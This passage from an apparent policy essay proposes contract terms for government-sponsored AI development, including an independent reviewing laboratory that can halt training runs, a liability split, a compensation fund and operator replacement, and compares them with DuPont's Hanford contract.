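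The reviewing laboratory would employ its own experts and sell no models. It could stop a training run, and the Secretary of Energy could overrule it only by sending written reasons to the responsible committees of Congress within ten days. The AEC, by contrast, did not have to explain to anyone outside the programme why it refused longer cooling at Hanford.

Under the liability clause, an accident that caused $3 billion of harm would cost the developer $600 million and the government $2.4 billion. The developer would lose its whole fee but could stay in business. If a precaution cut the chance of such an accident from 5 percent to 2 percent, it would save the developer an expected $18 million (3 percent of $600 million), and the government would pay for the precaution. DuPont's terms gave it no such incentive. The clause would not make the developer more careful about harm beyond $600 million,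 so the reviewing laboratory's power to stop the work would matter most for the worst risks.

The government's promise should have a ceiling that Congress has approved, and it should lapse if the managers in charge of training or security act in bad faith. DuPont's clause counted only misconduct by its corporate officers. A public fund, which Hanford's neighbours did not have, should pay injured people directly, without making them prove that anyone was careless.

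The clause on replacing the operator is the most likely to disappoint the government. Clinton Laboratories changed operators smoothly in 1945, but an AI developer's researchers would have good offers elsewhere and probably shares in the departing company. Through the contract, the government could offer them pay to stay and forbid the developer to punish those who did, but it could not force them to stay. If most of them left, the government would own a $40 billion site and a model that nobody there knew how to improve.
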